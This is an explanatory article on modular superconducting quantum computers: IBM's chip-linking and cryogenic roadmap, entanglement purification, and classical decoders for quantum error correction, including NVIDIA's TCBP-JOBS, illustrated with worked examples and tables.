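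Modules help most with yield and crosstalk. They do little about wiring, because a thousand qubits need roughly as many control lines on two chips as on one. Fitting more lines requires a refrigerator with more room. In August, IBM (2026) joined two box-shaped cryogenic modules into a single cold space and cooled them below 15 millikelvin, or 0.015 degrees above absolute zero. Each cryogenic module has up to 12 times the wiring space of IBM's most widely used systems.

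### Three ways to combine processors

The tightest arrangement puts several chips in one refrigerator and links them with short superconducting cables. IBM calls its version an l-coupler. El Español's *IBM avanza en su ordenador cuántico tolerante a fallos* (2026) describes it as an aluminium cable that allows operations between separate processors. IBM's joined cryogenic modules also belong here because they share one cold space.

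Engineers can also link processors in separate refrigerators. Superconducting qubits exchange information through single microwave photons, but anything at room temperature also emits microwaves. At 5 gigahertz, a typical frequency for these qubits, a room-temperature cable would contain about 1,250 stray photons for every signal photon, so the cable has to be cold along its whole length.

In the loosest arrangement, the processors have no quantum link and exchange only classical data. Ten processors can run the same circuit and pool their shots, which gives ten times as many samples but does not allow a larger circuit. To run a circuit too large for one processor, researchers can "cut" it. They replace each gate that would join two processors with operations that each processor can do alone, run many variants, and combine the results with positive and negative weights. Much of the sum cancels,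 so a standard method needs about nine times as many shots for each controlled-NOT gate it removes. Ten cuts therefore require 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as many shots. At its top speed, Nighthawk r2 could finish a 1,000-shot job in a hundredth of a second, but with ten cuts the same job would take more than a year.

The Fermilab platform can study this last arrangement. IBM wants the platform to help several processors work together on large numbers of samples, and pooling shots would fit that goal. IBM did not include a quantum link in the hardware it announced.

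Researchers could still imitate a small two-module machine on a Nighthawk chip. A line across the middle of its 10-by-12 grid leaves 60 qubits on each side, with ten couplers crossing it. Researchers could treat those couplers as links by adding delays and random errors to every gate that uses them. The GPUs could simulate larger modules. Neither method would show how a real cable fails, for example by losing photons or letting in heat.

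### A computer built from gross-code modules

The paper *Tour de gross* contains IBM's most detailed design for a modular quantum computer. Its basic unit is a code module, which stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones. A logical processing unit (LPU) of 90 more qubits performs operations on them, and an adapter of 22 connects the module to a neighbour, bringing the total to 400 physical qubits. Separate factory modules prepare the special states that T gates use up. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, a factory needs 454 qubits, plus 29 to connect it.

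Nighthawk r3 has enough qubits for such a module but lacks the connections it needs. Each check in the gross code involves six data qubits, two of them far away, and some qubits need seven connections when the LPU is attached. A qubit on Nighthawk's square grid has at most four.

The machine computes mainly by measuring joint properties of logical qubits, such as whether two of them agree, without revealing their individual values. The LPU has direct access to only two of the 12 logical qubits. To reach the others, the machine shifts the stored information around the code until the right one is in position. A joint measurement then lasts about ten rounds of checks, so that one faulty reading doesn't spoil the result. The whole measurement takes as long as 15 ordinary rounds.

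A measurement across two modules needs checks that include data qubits from both. For each check, a coupler creates a Bell pair, the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, with one qubit in each module. Each half of the pair interacts with the check's data qubits in its own module and is then measured. Each result is random on its own, but whether the two agree gives the result of the check, without moving any data qubits between modules.

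The design assumes that a coupler can produce a Bell pair in less time than one round of checks. If so, a measurement between modules takes no longer than one within a module. It is much less reliable, however. For the gross code, the simulated chances of a logical error are:

| Operation | Physical error rate 0.1% | Physical error rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| One round of checks | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
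| Measurement within a module | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Measurement between modules | 2 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

These errors affect every T gate, because each one needs a special state that the machine brings in from a factory through a measurement between modules. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, the links alone would cause about 200 logical errors over the 100,000 hard gates in the Department of Energy's 2028 target. At 0.01%, the link and the factory together fail about nine times in 100 million T gates, so all 100,000 would succeed about 99% of the time. That failure rate is still nine times the 10⁻⁸ that the department had in mind.

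The larger two-gross code should do better. The IBM team assumed that its measurements between modules would have an error rate of 10⁻⁹ at a physical error rate of 0.1%, and left justifying this to future work.

The team does not consider the weak links a fundamental problem. It suspects that the adapter's layout lets too many small groups of errors go unnoticed and that the decoder handled the adapter poorly, both of which can be fixed. However, the simulations treat every connection as equally noisy, and the team warns that real couplers between modules may be ten times noisier than ordinary gates. Studies of simpler codes on a flat grid give some reason for optimism, because in those codes only the checks along the boundary use the noisy links.

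### From Loon to Starling

IBM plans to reach this design through a series of processors. Loon tests the connections within a chip. *Toward realization of quantum LDPC devices*, the abstract of an IBM talk, lists long-distance couplers, couplers that leave the plane of the chip, and active qubit reset among Loon's elements. Kookaburra is to combine a quantum memory with an LPU, which would make it the first complete code module. With Cockatoo, IBM (2025) intends to entangle two of these modules and avoid "impractically large chips". Starling, the full machine, will run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits, according to IBM.

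| Processor | Planned for | Purpose | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon | 2025 | Test long-range connections | IBM unveiled a 112-qubit chip |
| Kookaburra | 2026 | One module with memory and LPU | Delivery unconfirmed |
| Cockatoo | 2027 | Entangle two modules | IBM had linked simpler Nighthawk chips |
| Starling | 2028 (prototype), 2029 (full system) | T gates across modules, then 200 logical qubits | IBM had joined and cooled two cryogenic modules |

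Loon's arrival doesn't mean the gross code works on hardware. In Live Science's *IBM unveils two new quantum processors*, IBM's Oliver Dial said that every copy of the new features would have to work extremely well for Loon to serve as a fault-tolerant memory, and that yield might be low at first.

Kookaburra matters most for judging whether IBM is on schedule. Less than a month before the company's quantum conference in November 2026, Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* called a launch there very likely but unconfirmed by IBM. IBM's announcement on the opening day, 11 November, was about Nighthawk and did not mention Kookaburra. The chip may have appeared in another announcement, or it may be late.

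IBM's roadmap called for Nighthawk to run circuits of 7,500 gates in 2026, on up to three linked modules of 120 qubits each. IBM has met the gate target on a single chip. It has announced a test of links with the first version of Nighthawk, but not a three-module machine.

El Español reported that Starling would need about 12 cryogenic modules, and IBM expects each to hold thousands of qubits by then. That seems to be enough room for Starling's 200 logical qubits. IBM's design reserves one logical qubit in each code module for coordinating operations, so 200 logical qubits need 19 code modules. These contain 7,600 physical qubits with the gross code, or about 14,600 with the two-gross code, not counting factories.

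### How good the links are

Engineers rate a link by its fidelity, which is how closely the state that arrives matches the one they sent. A perfect link has a fidelity of 100%. IBM reported 99.3% for its Nighthawk test, in which four l-couplers joined the chips, and gave 99.9% as its target. Press accounts differ slightly, with Dotson giving 99.4% and Hardwareluxx an average of 99%. *Tour de gross* had cited 98.8% over 0.6 metres the year before, so links are improving.

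An error of 0.7% per transfer is still large, because a circuit that crosses the link 100 times would avoid link errors in only about half of its runs. At the target fidelity of 99.9%, it would avoid them in about 90%. Reaching that target would only bring the hardware to the more pessimistic noise level in IBM's simulations, where links cause 200 errors in 100,000 T gates.

IBM did not report a speed for the 2026 test. In its first l-coupler demonstration, on the Flamingo processor in 2024, a gate between chips took about 235 nanoseconds and had an error of about 3.5%. At that speed, one coupler could make about four Bell pairs in a one-microsecond round of checks.

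Links between refrigerators have much lower fidelity than IBM's l-couplers. In 2020, physicists at ETH Zurich connected superconducting qubits in two refrigerators through a cooled waveguide five metres long. They transferred states with an average fidelity of about 86% and made entangled pairs with a fidelity of about 80%. Pair fidelity is normally lower because average transfer fidelity is a more forgiving measure. If IBM's 99.3% is the same kind of average, its l-couplers would make entangled pairs with a fidelity of about 99%.

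### Making better pairs from bad ones

A poor link can still be useful, because two modules can turn several noisy Bell pairs into a better one. This process, called purification or distillation, needs only operations inside each module and an exchange of ordinary bits.

In this example, two modules share two entangled pairs, A and B, each with fidelity 0.90. The remaining 10% is assumed to divide equally among a bit flip, a phase flip, and both together, so each has a probability of 1/30. Each module applies a controlled-NOT gate from its half of pair A to its half of pair B, then measures its half of pair B. The modules compare results and keep pair A if the results match; otherwise, they discard it.

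The results differ when exactly one of the pairs has a bit flip. A pair has one, with or without a phase flip, with a probability of 2/30, or 1/15. The results therefore agree with probability

(14/15)² + (1/15)² ≈ 0.876.

Pair A is in the correct state if neither pair had an error, or if both had only a phase flip, because the gates then make the two flips cancel. The chance of this is

0.9² + (1/30)² ≈ 0.811.

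Dividing the second number by the first gives the fidelity of the surviving pairs, about 0.926. The procedure succeeds about 88% of the time, so each improved pair uses 2.3 original pairs on average.

That is a small gain for more than twice as many pairs. The comparison detects most bit flips, but it misses phase flips and also transfers phase flips from pair B to pair A. About 93% of the remaining errors are pure phase flips, so a second round is much more effective if the modules check two improved pairs for phase flips instead. This raises the fidelity to about 0.989. Producing one such pair takes 5.3 original pairs on average.

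This assumes perfect gates and measurements within the modules. Real gates add errors, so purification can't make a pair much better than the gates used for it. Purification also takes time. At Flamingo's speed, one coupler takes about 1.2 microseconds to make 5.3 pairs, slightly longer than the round in which the machine needs the result. More couplers would help, but Nighthawk r3 will have only ten for an edge that must be roughly 20 to 25 qubits long.

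### Fermilab's part

Purification also requires storing the first pair while the machine makes the second and the modules compare results. Nighthawk's qubits lose their energy too quickly to be ideal for this storage.

Fermilab's SQMS Center works with superconducting cavities, hollow metal chambers that trap microwaves. Accelerators use these cavities to push particles to high energies, and physicists have spent decades reducing the losses in the cavity walls. Low losses also let a cavity hold a single photon for a long time. In 2020, Fermilab physicists reported lifetimes of up to two seconds, about 10,000 times longer than Nighthawk's 200 microseconds. Those cavities were empty, and attaching a qubit to write and read a cavity's state shortens the lifetime considerably. But even a cavity with a 10-millisecond lifetime would have a 0.2% chance of losing a photon in 20 microseconds, compared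 with about 10% for a Nighthawk qubit.

A longer-lived memory allows more attempts at a link and more rounds of purification, but it doesn't reduce photon loss in transit, which depends on the cable and its connectors. SQMS is also working on those. Fermilab described plans to develop dense, low-loss connections based on its cavities, and to explore with IBM whether high-quality microwave cables could link parts of a commercial machine.

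Cavities are bulkier than qubits on a chip, which is one reason SQMS has been developing a large refrigerator called Colossus. It will have five cubic metres of space at about 0.01 kelvin. IBM agreed to contribute specifications so that a similar cooling system might suit its own future computers. Colossus could reduce the need for links between refrigerators, because more processors would fit inside one.

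As part of the collaboration, IBM (2025) set a goal in November 2025 of entangling two of its quantum computers, housed in separate refrigerators, over a microwave network within five years. A new interface, the quantum networking unit, would connect each computer to the link. IBM called this a "proposed study". The Department of Energy had approved IBM's membership of SQMS in 2024, subject to a legal agreement, but more than a year later IBM was still discussing the research with the center.

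For distances of hundreds of metres or more, IBM hopes to work on optical links with Q-NEXT, a quantum research center at Argonne National Laboratory. Optical signals can travel through fibre at room temperature without being obscured by stray photons, but the links still lack an efficient device for converting single microwave photons into optical ones. Under a separate agreement with the networking company Cisco, IBM aims to demonstrate several networked quantum computers within five years (IBM, 2025).

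### Modules or bigger chips?

IBM's plans suggest that links are worth avoiding while chips can still be made larger. In 2025, the company planned to reach 1,080 qubits in 2028 by linking up to nine Nighthawk chips. It now plans to reach 1,040 in 2027 by linking two larger chips. This reduces the number of boundaries between chips from at least eight to one, and any circuit that stays within a chip avoids the noisy links.

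Bigger chips can only delay the need for modules. At 11 usable logical qubits per module, the viscosity calculation would need 3,000 code modules. It would also send at least 23 billion T gates across links, so a 99% chance of avoiding link errors would require an error rate below one in two trillion. The rates IBM assumes for the two-gross code are well below this limit at a physical error rate of 0.01%, but more than 2,000 times too high at 0.1%. The calculation therefore needs better links as much as it needs better qubits.

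The tenfold advantage over surface-code machines in *Tour de gross* comes from its error-correcting code. Surface-code machines can also be modular, so the advantage is not an argument for modules as such.

The stronger arguments for modules are practical. A manufacturer can test each chip before using it, and engineers can replace one without rebuilding the computer. Separate refrigerators would also let technicians warm up one module for repairs while the others kept running. IBM's pair of cryogenic modules took almost five days just to cool to 4 kelvin, so when modules share a cold space, every repair means a long shutdown for all of them.

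IBM does not seem to need links between refrigerators for Starling, since its cryogenic modules are meant to connect into one shared cold space. IBM's five-year goal with SQMS runs to late 2030, a year after Starling is due, so Fermilab's work on those links is more likely to matter for later machines.

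## How a decoder infers errors from a syndrome

Error correction requires a classical decoder to find the faults that probably caused a given syndrome, whether the qubits are on one chip or on several linked modules. A fault is any single thing that can go wrong, such as a flipped qubit, a bad gate or a wrong measurement.

The decoder works from a table of 0s and 1s, the matrix H. Each row stands for a check and each column for a possible fault. An entry is 1 if that fault changes the result of that check. A list p gives the probability of each fault, and the syndrome s has a 1 for each check with an unexpected result. The unknown is e, which has a 1 for each fault that occurred. Two faults that change the same check cancel, so the decoder has to solve

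He = s

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. There are usually a great many solutions, and it needs a likely one.

If faults occur independently, the probability of a fault set is a product with one factor for each possible fault. Compared with the case where nothing goes wrong, each fault in the set multiplies the probability by p/(1 − p). Logarithms turn this product into a sum, in which each fault has a cost of

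w = ln((1 − p)/p).

Rare faults have high costs, and the most probable fault set is the one with the lowest total.

### A three-bit example

The three-bit repetition code has one check on bits 1 and 2 and another on bits 2 and 3, so the rows of H are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The syndrome (1, 0) means only the first check failed, so either bit 1 flipped or bits 2 and 3 both did.

If every bit has a 1% chance of flipping, each flip has a weight of 4.6. Bit 1 alone then has a weight of 4.6, while bits 2 and 3 together have a weight of 9.2, so the decoder chooses bit 1, which is 99 times as likely. If bit 1 instead flips only 0.1% of the time and the other two flip 10% of the time, bit 1 has a weight of 6.9, while bits 2 and 3 together have a weight of 4.4. The decoder now chooses bits 2 and 3, which is about 12 times as likely, even though the syndrome is the same. This is why *Quantum error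 correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) treats a good description of the hardware's noise as a precondition for error correction.

In a simulation, researchers know which faults occurred, so they can score the decoder. A second matrix, L, records which logical values each fault flips. In *TCBP-JOBS*, the paper on NVIDIA's new decoder, Howe, Maurya and colleagues (2026) count a success when the inferred faults flip the same logical values as the real ones. For the three-bit code, L can be the single row (1, 0, 0), because bit 1 alone gives the logical value once the correction is complete. Flipping bit 1 changes that value but flipping bits 2 and 3 doesn't, so a decoder that mistakes one for the other causes a logical error.

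### Different faults with the same effect

Many different sets of faults in a quantum code can have the same effect on the stored information, a property called degeneracy, so a decoder doesn't always have to find the faults that occurred.

*Hardness of decoding quantum stabilizer codes* (Iyer and Poulin, 2013) gives an example from the toric code, a surface code whose edges wrap around. Four qubits lie on the sides of a small square, and the checks at two opposite corners fail. Two of the qubits form one path between those corners and the other two form another, so errors on either pair would explain the failed checks. If the errors lie on one path and the decoder corrects the other, the errors and the correction together flip all four qubits. That operation is one of the code's checks, so it leaves every encoded state unchanged and the correction still succeeds.

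Fault sets with the same logical effect form a class, and the decoder succeeds if it picks the right class. The most likely fault set is therefore not always the best answer. Suppose that eleven fault sets fit a syndrome, and one is three times as likely as each of the other ten, which all belong to a different class from it. A decoder that picks the most likely fault set is right 3 times in 13, while one that adds up the probabilities in each class and picks the most likely class is right 10 times in 13.

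Both tasks are hard in general. NVIDIA's model of 12 rounds of checks on the gross code has 67,752 possible faults, too many for a computer to try every combination. Finding the most likely error is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Iyer and Poulin proved that finding the most likely class is #P-complete, a harder category that involves counting solutions. But these results concern the worst case, and some codes have a structure that makes decoding much easier.

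Most practical decoders look for the most likely error and ignore the classes. At low enough error rates this makes no difference, according to Iyer and Poulin. Nearer the threshold it can matter a lot. For the toric code, at some noise levels, a class-based decoder becomes more reliable as the code grows, while a most-likely-error decoder ends up no better than random guessing.

### Matching on the surface code

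The surface code is one of the easier cases because errors leave simple patterns in how the checks change from one round to the next. A detector compares a check's result with the previous one and fires if they differ. A flipped data qubit makes two neighbouring detectors fire, or one if the qubit is at the edge of the code. A wrong measurement makes the same detector fire twice, because the result changes and then changes back.

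So if the detectors are points in space and time, each fault is a line between two points, or between a point and the boundary. Where two faults meet, their effects cancel, and a chain of faults shows up only at its ends. *Topological quantum memory*, a founding paper on the surface code, proposed choosing the chains with the lowest total cost. The standard method has four steps:

1. Mark the detectors that fired.
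2. Find the cheapest chain between each pair of them, and from each one to the boundary.
3. Choose the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.
4. Correct the qubits along the chosen chains.

The third step requires looking at all the pairs together. Suppose four detectors, A, B, C and D, fire along a line far from any boundary. A and B are three faults apart, B and C are two, and C and D are three. Pairing the closest two first joins B to C, but then joining A to D takes a chain of eight faults, for a total of ten. Pairing A with B and C with D takes only six.

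Edmonds' blossom algorithm, from the 1960s, finds the best pairing exactly, in a time that grows at worst as the cube of the number of points. *Sparse Blossom* (2023) describes a version that grows a region around each detector that fired and considers pairs as their regions meet, which avoids calculating a chain for every pair. This version handles about a million errors per second on one processor core.

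Ordinary matching loses information even on the surface code. A Y error, which combines a bit flip and a phase flip, changes checks of both kinds and can set off four detectors, but ordinary matching treats it as two unrelated faults. Correlated matching recovers some of the lost information by adjusting the weights it assigns to one kind of flip where it has found the other.

Matching doesn't work on the gross code. Each qubit takes part in three checks of each kind, so a single bit flip changes three checks, but matching represents each error as a line that can connect only two.

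### Belief propagation

Belief propagation (BP) can run on any code. It passes numbers back and forth between faults and checks to estimate how likely each fault is, instead of looking for a whole fault set.

Each fault starts with a score equal to its cost. A positive score means that the fault probably did not occur, and a negative score means that it probably did. In every round, each fault sends its score to each of its checks, leaving out whatever that check contributed the round before. Check a then sends fault i the number

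m(a→i) = (−1)^(s_a) × 2 artanh[ ∏ tanh(m(j→a)/2) ],

where the product runs over all the other faults j that affect the check. The fault adds the numbers it receives to its original cost, and the result is its new score.

When a check involves only two bits, the formula is very simple. Each bit receives the other bit's number, with the sign reversed if the check failed. For the three-bit code with syndrome (1, 0) and flip probabilities of 1%, the scores are:

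| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| After one round | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| After two rounds | −4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

After one round, bit 1 has a 50% chance of having flipped, because the failed check could be explained equally well by a flip in bit 1 or bit 2. In the second round, BP uses the evidence from the passed check that bit 2 probably didn't flip, which makes a flip in bit 1 more likely. Bit 1's score of −4.6 corresponds to a 99% chance of a flip, which matches the exact answer. BP then stops because the faults with negative scores reproduce the syndrome.

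Belief propagation gives exact probabilities when the network of faults and checks has no loops, and the work in each round grows only in proportion to the network's size. On classical codes with few short loops, it is fast and accurate enough for Wi-Fi and 5G.

### Why BP fails to settle on quantum codes

Quantum codes can't avoid short loops, because a bit-flip check and a phase-flip check that overlap must share at least two qubits. Otherwise, measuring one check would disturb the other. The path from the first check through one shared qubit to the second check, and back through the other qubit, is a loop. BP passes numbers around this loop and, when they return to where they started, counts them again as if they were new evidence. The scores can become overconfident or keep swinging back and forth.

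Degeneracy is the other problem. *On the iterative decoding of sparse quantum codes* (Poulin and Chung, 2008) shows this with a two-qubit code. A bit flip on either qubit produces the same syndrome, and flipping either qubit repairs the state. The qubits are symmetric, so BP gives them identical scores. Its correction must then flip both qubits or neither, and neither correction repairs the state. More rounds of BP don't help, and exact probabilities for each qubit wouldn't either, because they would also be identical.

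Poulin and Chung broke such ties by making small random changes to the fault probabilities. This improved the results, but in nearly all the remaining failures BP still found no correction that fitted the syndrome, so the decoder, rather than the code, limited performance in those tests.

The same problem is very common in realistic simulations. Howe and colleagues ran ten rounds of BP on a distance-11 surface code with 0.2% noise, and it failed to converge on 92.5% of shots. On the gross code with 0.3% noise, it failed on every shot.

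### Ordered statistics decoding

BP's scores are still useful when they don't produce a valid correction. *Degenerate Quantum LDPC Codes With Good Finite Length Performance* (Panteleev and Kalachev, 2019) combined BP with ordered statistics decoding (OSD), a method from classical coding that turns a ranking of faults into a correction that always fits the syndrome.

OSD sorts the columns of H so that the faults that seem most likely come first. Going down the list, it keeps each column that isn't a combination of columns it has already kept, until it has enough to produce any possible syndrome. It then assumes that none of the other faults occurred. This leaves a set of equations with exactly one solution, which the computer finds by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. OSD breaks the two-qubit tie because one qubit has to come first in the list.

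The columns for the three-bit code are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and any two of them can be combined to produce any syndrome. If the ranking starts with bits 1 and 2, the only solution using those bits for the syndrome (1, 0) is a flip of bit 1. If a poor ranking starts with bits 2 and 3, the only solution is a flip of both, which is 99 times less likely when each bit has a 1% chance of flipping.

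This basic version is OSD-0. Higher-order OSD tries to make up for a poor ranking by switching on some of the excluded faults and solving again. In the example, switching on bit 1 accounts for the whole syndrome, so bits 2 and 3 stay off and OSD finds a better correction, with a total weight of 4.6 instead of 9.2. On a large code, OSD can't try every combination. *Decision-tree decoders for general quantum LDPC codes* (2025) describes the usual compromise, the combination sweep, which tries each excluded fault alone and then pairs from a short list of the most likely ones. A list of ten faults gives 45 pairs. If the best correction needs three excluded faults, the sweep misses it.

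BP with OSD improved on BP alone by several orders of magnitude for many codes, and it became the default decoder for codes like the gross code. It slows down quickly on larger problems, because Gaussian elimination takes about eight times as long when the problem doubles in size. Ye, Wecker and Delfosse (2025), in *Beam search decoder for quantum LDPC codes*, followed several possible values for the least certain faults and reached a logical error rate 17 times lower than BP with OSD on the gross code at 0.1% noise. Banfi, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Best-First Ordered Statistics Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes*, kept OSD but tried the candidates in order of likelihood, and matched the standard version with a hundredth as many candidates.

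BP with OSD can also get worse when it has more information. Ye and colleagues found that, on a smaller relative of the gross code, it did worse when it used all the checks together than when it handled bit flips and phase flips separately, probably because the combined problem has many more short loops. The extra information should help, since Y errors affect both kinds of check, and their own decoder used it to cut its error rate roughly in half.

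TCBP-JOBS keeps the combination of BP and OSD but improves the ranking and searches from many rankings instead of one.

### Tesseract's search

Beni, Higgott and Shutty (2025) take the opposite approach in Google's *Tesseract*. They start with a method that always finds the most likely error but takes exponential time, then look for ways to speed it up.

The search begins with an empty fault set and adds one fault at a time. Each fault has a weight, which is lower for more likely faults. The simplest method would always extend the set with the lowest total weight, and stop when that set reproduces the syndrome. This wastes a lot of time on sets whose weight is low only because they explain very little. Tesseract uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes, which adds an estimate of the weight still to come. To calculate the estimate, Tesseract divides each available fault's weight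 among the unexplained detectors it could explain, then adds up the smallest share for each detector. The estimate never exceeds the true remaining weight, so it can't cause the search to rule out the best answer.

In the three-bit code, suppose bit 1 has an error probability of 0.1% and the other two have 10%. An error on bit 1 has a weight of 6.9 and explains the whole syndrome. An error on bit 2 has a weight of 2.2 but leaves the second check unexplained. Explaining that check will add at least another 2.2, so the estimated total is 4.4. Tesseract follows this lower estimate first and adds bit 3, which completes the explanation with a total weight of 4.4. It can then stop, because every other route has a weight of at least 6.9.

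The order in which faults are added to a set makes no difference, but a naive search would treat each order as a separate route, and ten faults can be added in about 3.6 million orders. Tesseract avoids this duplication by always working on the first unexplained detector in a fixed list and excluding faults that would only recreate a set it can reach another way.

That shortcut is safe, but *Belief Propagation-Informed Tesseract Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026) explains that others can lose the best answer. One assumes that at most two of the chosen faults affect any one detector. Another drops any set of faults that leaves many more detectors unexplained than the best set so far, typically about 20 more. Tesseract also stops if it reaches a fixed number of steps without finding an answer, and Beni and colleagues count those shots as failures.

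The shortcuts reduce accuracy only slightly at moderate noise. At physical error rates up to 0.1%, Tesseract was nearly as accurate as an exact solver on surface codes and the related color codes, and about five times faster. On the gross code and related codes, its logical error rates were 10 to 100 times lower than those of BP with OSD.

### How the decoder changes the verdict on a code

A code's performance depends on the number of ways it can fail as well as on its distance. *The role of entropy in topological quantum error correction* (Beverland, Brown and colleagues, 2018) compared two layouts of the surface code with similar numbers of qubits. One had a distance about 40% larger but many more ways for the smallest harmful errors to occur. At noise levels above about half the threshold, in codes of up to roughly 2,500 qubits, the layout with the smaller distance did slightly better.

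Comparing codes therefore requires simulating them with a decoder. Beni and colleagues simulated the gross code with 0.1% noise and looked for surface codes that protected 12 logical qubits as well as it did. They did this once with fast decoders (BP with OSD for the gross code and correlated matching for the surface codes) and once with Tesseract for both types of code. They then repeated the comparison with the gross code's long-range connections ten times noisier.

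| | Fast decoders | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent surface-code distance | 11 | 13 to 15 |
| Saving in physical qubits | 10 times | 14 to 19 times |
| Equivalent distance with noisy long-range connections | 5 | 7 |
| Saving with noisy long-range connections | 2 times | 4 times |

A surface-code logical qubit of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, so 12 of them need 2,892 at distance 11, about ten times the gross code's 288. At distance 15 they need 5,388, almost 19 times as many as the gross code.

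Tesseract helps the gross code more than it helps surface codes because the gross code's fast decoder was further from the best possible result, whereas matching already does well on surface codes. Comparing the codes with fast decoders therefore makes the gross code look worse than it is, and a designer who relied on that comparison could reject a good code because of a poor decoder.

Assuming noisy long-range connections reduces the saving by a factor of four or five, while a better decoder at most doubles it. The simulations cover only storage, so they leave out errors from logical operations.

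The larger saving also requires a decoder as accurate as Tesseract. On codes like the gross code, Tesseract can take seconds per round of checks, according to Howe and colleagues, but a superconducting computer produces a new round about every microsecond. Until a much faster decoder reaches the same accuracy, a tenfold saving is the safer assumption for planning a superconducting machine.

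## How the TCBP-JOBS decoder works

TCBP-JOBS begins with ten rounds of belief propagation (BP), which estimates how likely each fault is. If the faults with high estimates reproduce the syndrome, the decoder returns them and stops. Otherwise, trajectory-calibrated belief propagation (TCBP) uses a small neural network to rank the faults better than BP does. Jittered OSD beam search (JOBS) then makes random changes to that ranking and searches for a good correction from each version.

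If the decoder stops after BP, it may return a correction that fits the syndrome but isn't the most likely one. Howe and colleagues checked for this by also running JOBS on those shots. In tests covering 360 million shots, JOBS changed only five decisions.

### Why BP's final scores mislead

Ordered statistics decoding (OSD) ranks the faults by their BP scores after the last round, with the lowest (most likely) first. This can go badly wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose faults A and B each have a 1% chance of occurring, both change the same two checks, and both checks fail. If there are no other faults, exactly one of the two must have occurred, so the correct probability for each is 50%.

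Both faults start with a score of 4.6. In the first round, each check sends each fault the other fault's score with the sign reversed. Both scores become 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6 = −4.6, which would mean that both faults occurred. But then their effects would cancel and neither check would fail. In the second round, each fault sends each check its starting score plus the other check's message, which is 4.6 − 4.6 = 0. The checks then send back 0, and both scores return to 4.6, which would mean that neither fault occurred. The third round repeats the first, so BP never converges.

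After ten rounds, A and B have the same scores as at the start, and OSD ranks them behind every fault with a slightly lower score. After nine rounds, OSD would have ranked them near the top. According to IBM, BP sometimes alternates between two solutions in this way on the family of codes that includes the gross code.

A fault's score history is more informative than its final score. A score that jumps by 9.2 every round clearly belongs to a fault in an unresolved conflict, whichever round BP stops on. On larger codes, the score of a real fault may dip sharply and then recover, while the score of a fault that never occurred drifts slowly to a lower final value. A simple remedy is to rank faults by their lowest score in any round. This captures the dip, but not when it happened or whether it lasted.

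An earlier version of the decoder that now includes TCBP-JOBS already had an option to return the scores from every round, according to NVIDIA's *class nv_qldpc_decoder*.

### Turning the history into a probability

TCBP feeds 14 numbers about each fault into its neural network. Ten are the scores from the ten rounds. The other four are the round in which the score was lowest, the number of times the score changed direction, the size of the last change, and the fault's original cost. For fault A, the lowest score first appears in round one, the score changes direction eight times, the last change is +9.2, and the original cost is 4.6.

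The network is small, with two hidden layers of 16 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The first layer has 16 × 15 = 240 adjustable weights and constants, the second has 16 × 17 = 272, and the output has 17, for a total of 529. The output is the probability that the fault occurred. TCBP uses the same 529 numbers for every fault, so the gross code's 67,752 faults take about 34 million multiplications, which is very little work for a GPU.

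This is the only machine learning in the decoder. The network processes one fault at a time, has no information about the layout of the code, and cannot check whether its outputs for different faults are consistent. Most neural decoders go straight from the syndrome to an answer, but this network does not produce a correction. Howe and colleagues note that neural decoders for codes like the gross code must be retrained for every code and noise model, and have had mixed results against BP with OSD.

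Training needs neither a quantum computer nor a simulation of a quantum circuit. The program gives each fault a random error rate between 0.01% and 1%, samples faults at those rates, and uses the matrix H to compute the syndrome. It then runs BP and records each fault's history and whether the fault occurred. A single simulated shot of the gross code therefore supplies 67,752 labelled examples. Fitting the network on one GPU took 11.5 seconds for the gross code and 9.8 seconds for a distance-11 surface code.

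Training with random error rates teaches the network what different histories mean, rather than the error rates of one machine. Howe and colleagues say that one trained model can work for a family of codes across sizes and noise levels. But the model works only with the BP settings used in training, since other settings would produce different histories.

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so faults assigned a probability of 10% should occur about 10% of the time. Howe and colleagues tested calibration on 65,536 simulated shots of the gross code at 0.3% noise. TCBP's probabilities were close to the true frequencies over the range that contains nearly all the faults, although the highest were slightly too high. BP's probabilities were accurate only above 10%. Below that, they were overconfident by a factor of 10 to 100, and more rounds of BP didn't help.

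Because the outputs are real probabilities, other decoders can use them too. On 2 December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described a version for surface codes that replaces JOBS with union-find, a fast method that grows clusters around failed checks until it can correct each cluster separately. This version runs on Groq chips, which NVIDIA designed to run AI models with very short delays.

### Testing the ranking by itself

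To find out how much the better ranking helps, Howe and colleagues ran the same ten rounds of BP on the same shots and passed the results to the basic version of OSD. They changed only how they ranked the faults, using BP's final scores, the lowest score in any round, or TCBP.

They also measured K*, the number of faults OSD has to take from the top of the list before some combination of them reproduces the syndrome. A better ranking should have a smaller K*.

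| | Final score | Lowest score | TCBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code, 0.2% noise: median K* | 112 | 75 | 51 |
| Surface code: failures in 204,800 shots | 285 | 248 | 136 |
| Gross code, 0.3% noise: median K* | 886 | 750 | 528 |
| Gross code: share of 32,768 shots that failed | 30.8% | 12.9% | 8.2% |

This is strong evidence that the ranking matters, because nothing else changed. On the gross code, 7,832 shots failed only with BP's final scores, and 427 failed only with TCBP. The network added 5–8% to the decoding time.

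Machine learning accounts for only part of the improvement. Simply using the lowest score achieves about four fifths of the reduction in failures on the gross code and about a quarter on the surface code. Compared with that method, TCBP reduces failures by 36% on the gross code and 45% on the surface code, a worthwhile gain for such a small network.

K* is only a rough guide to accuracy, because a short list can still lead to a correction with the wrong logical effect. On the gross code, switching from the final score to the lowest score reduces the median K* by only 15% but cuts failures by more than half.

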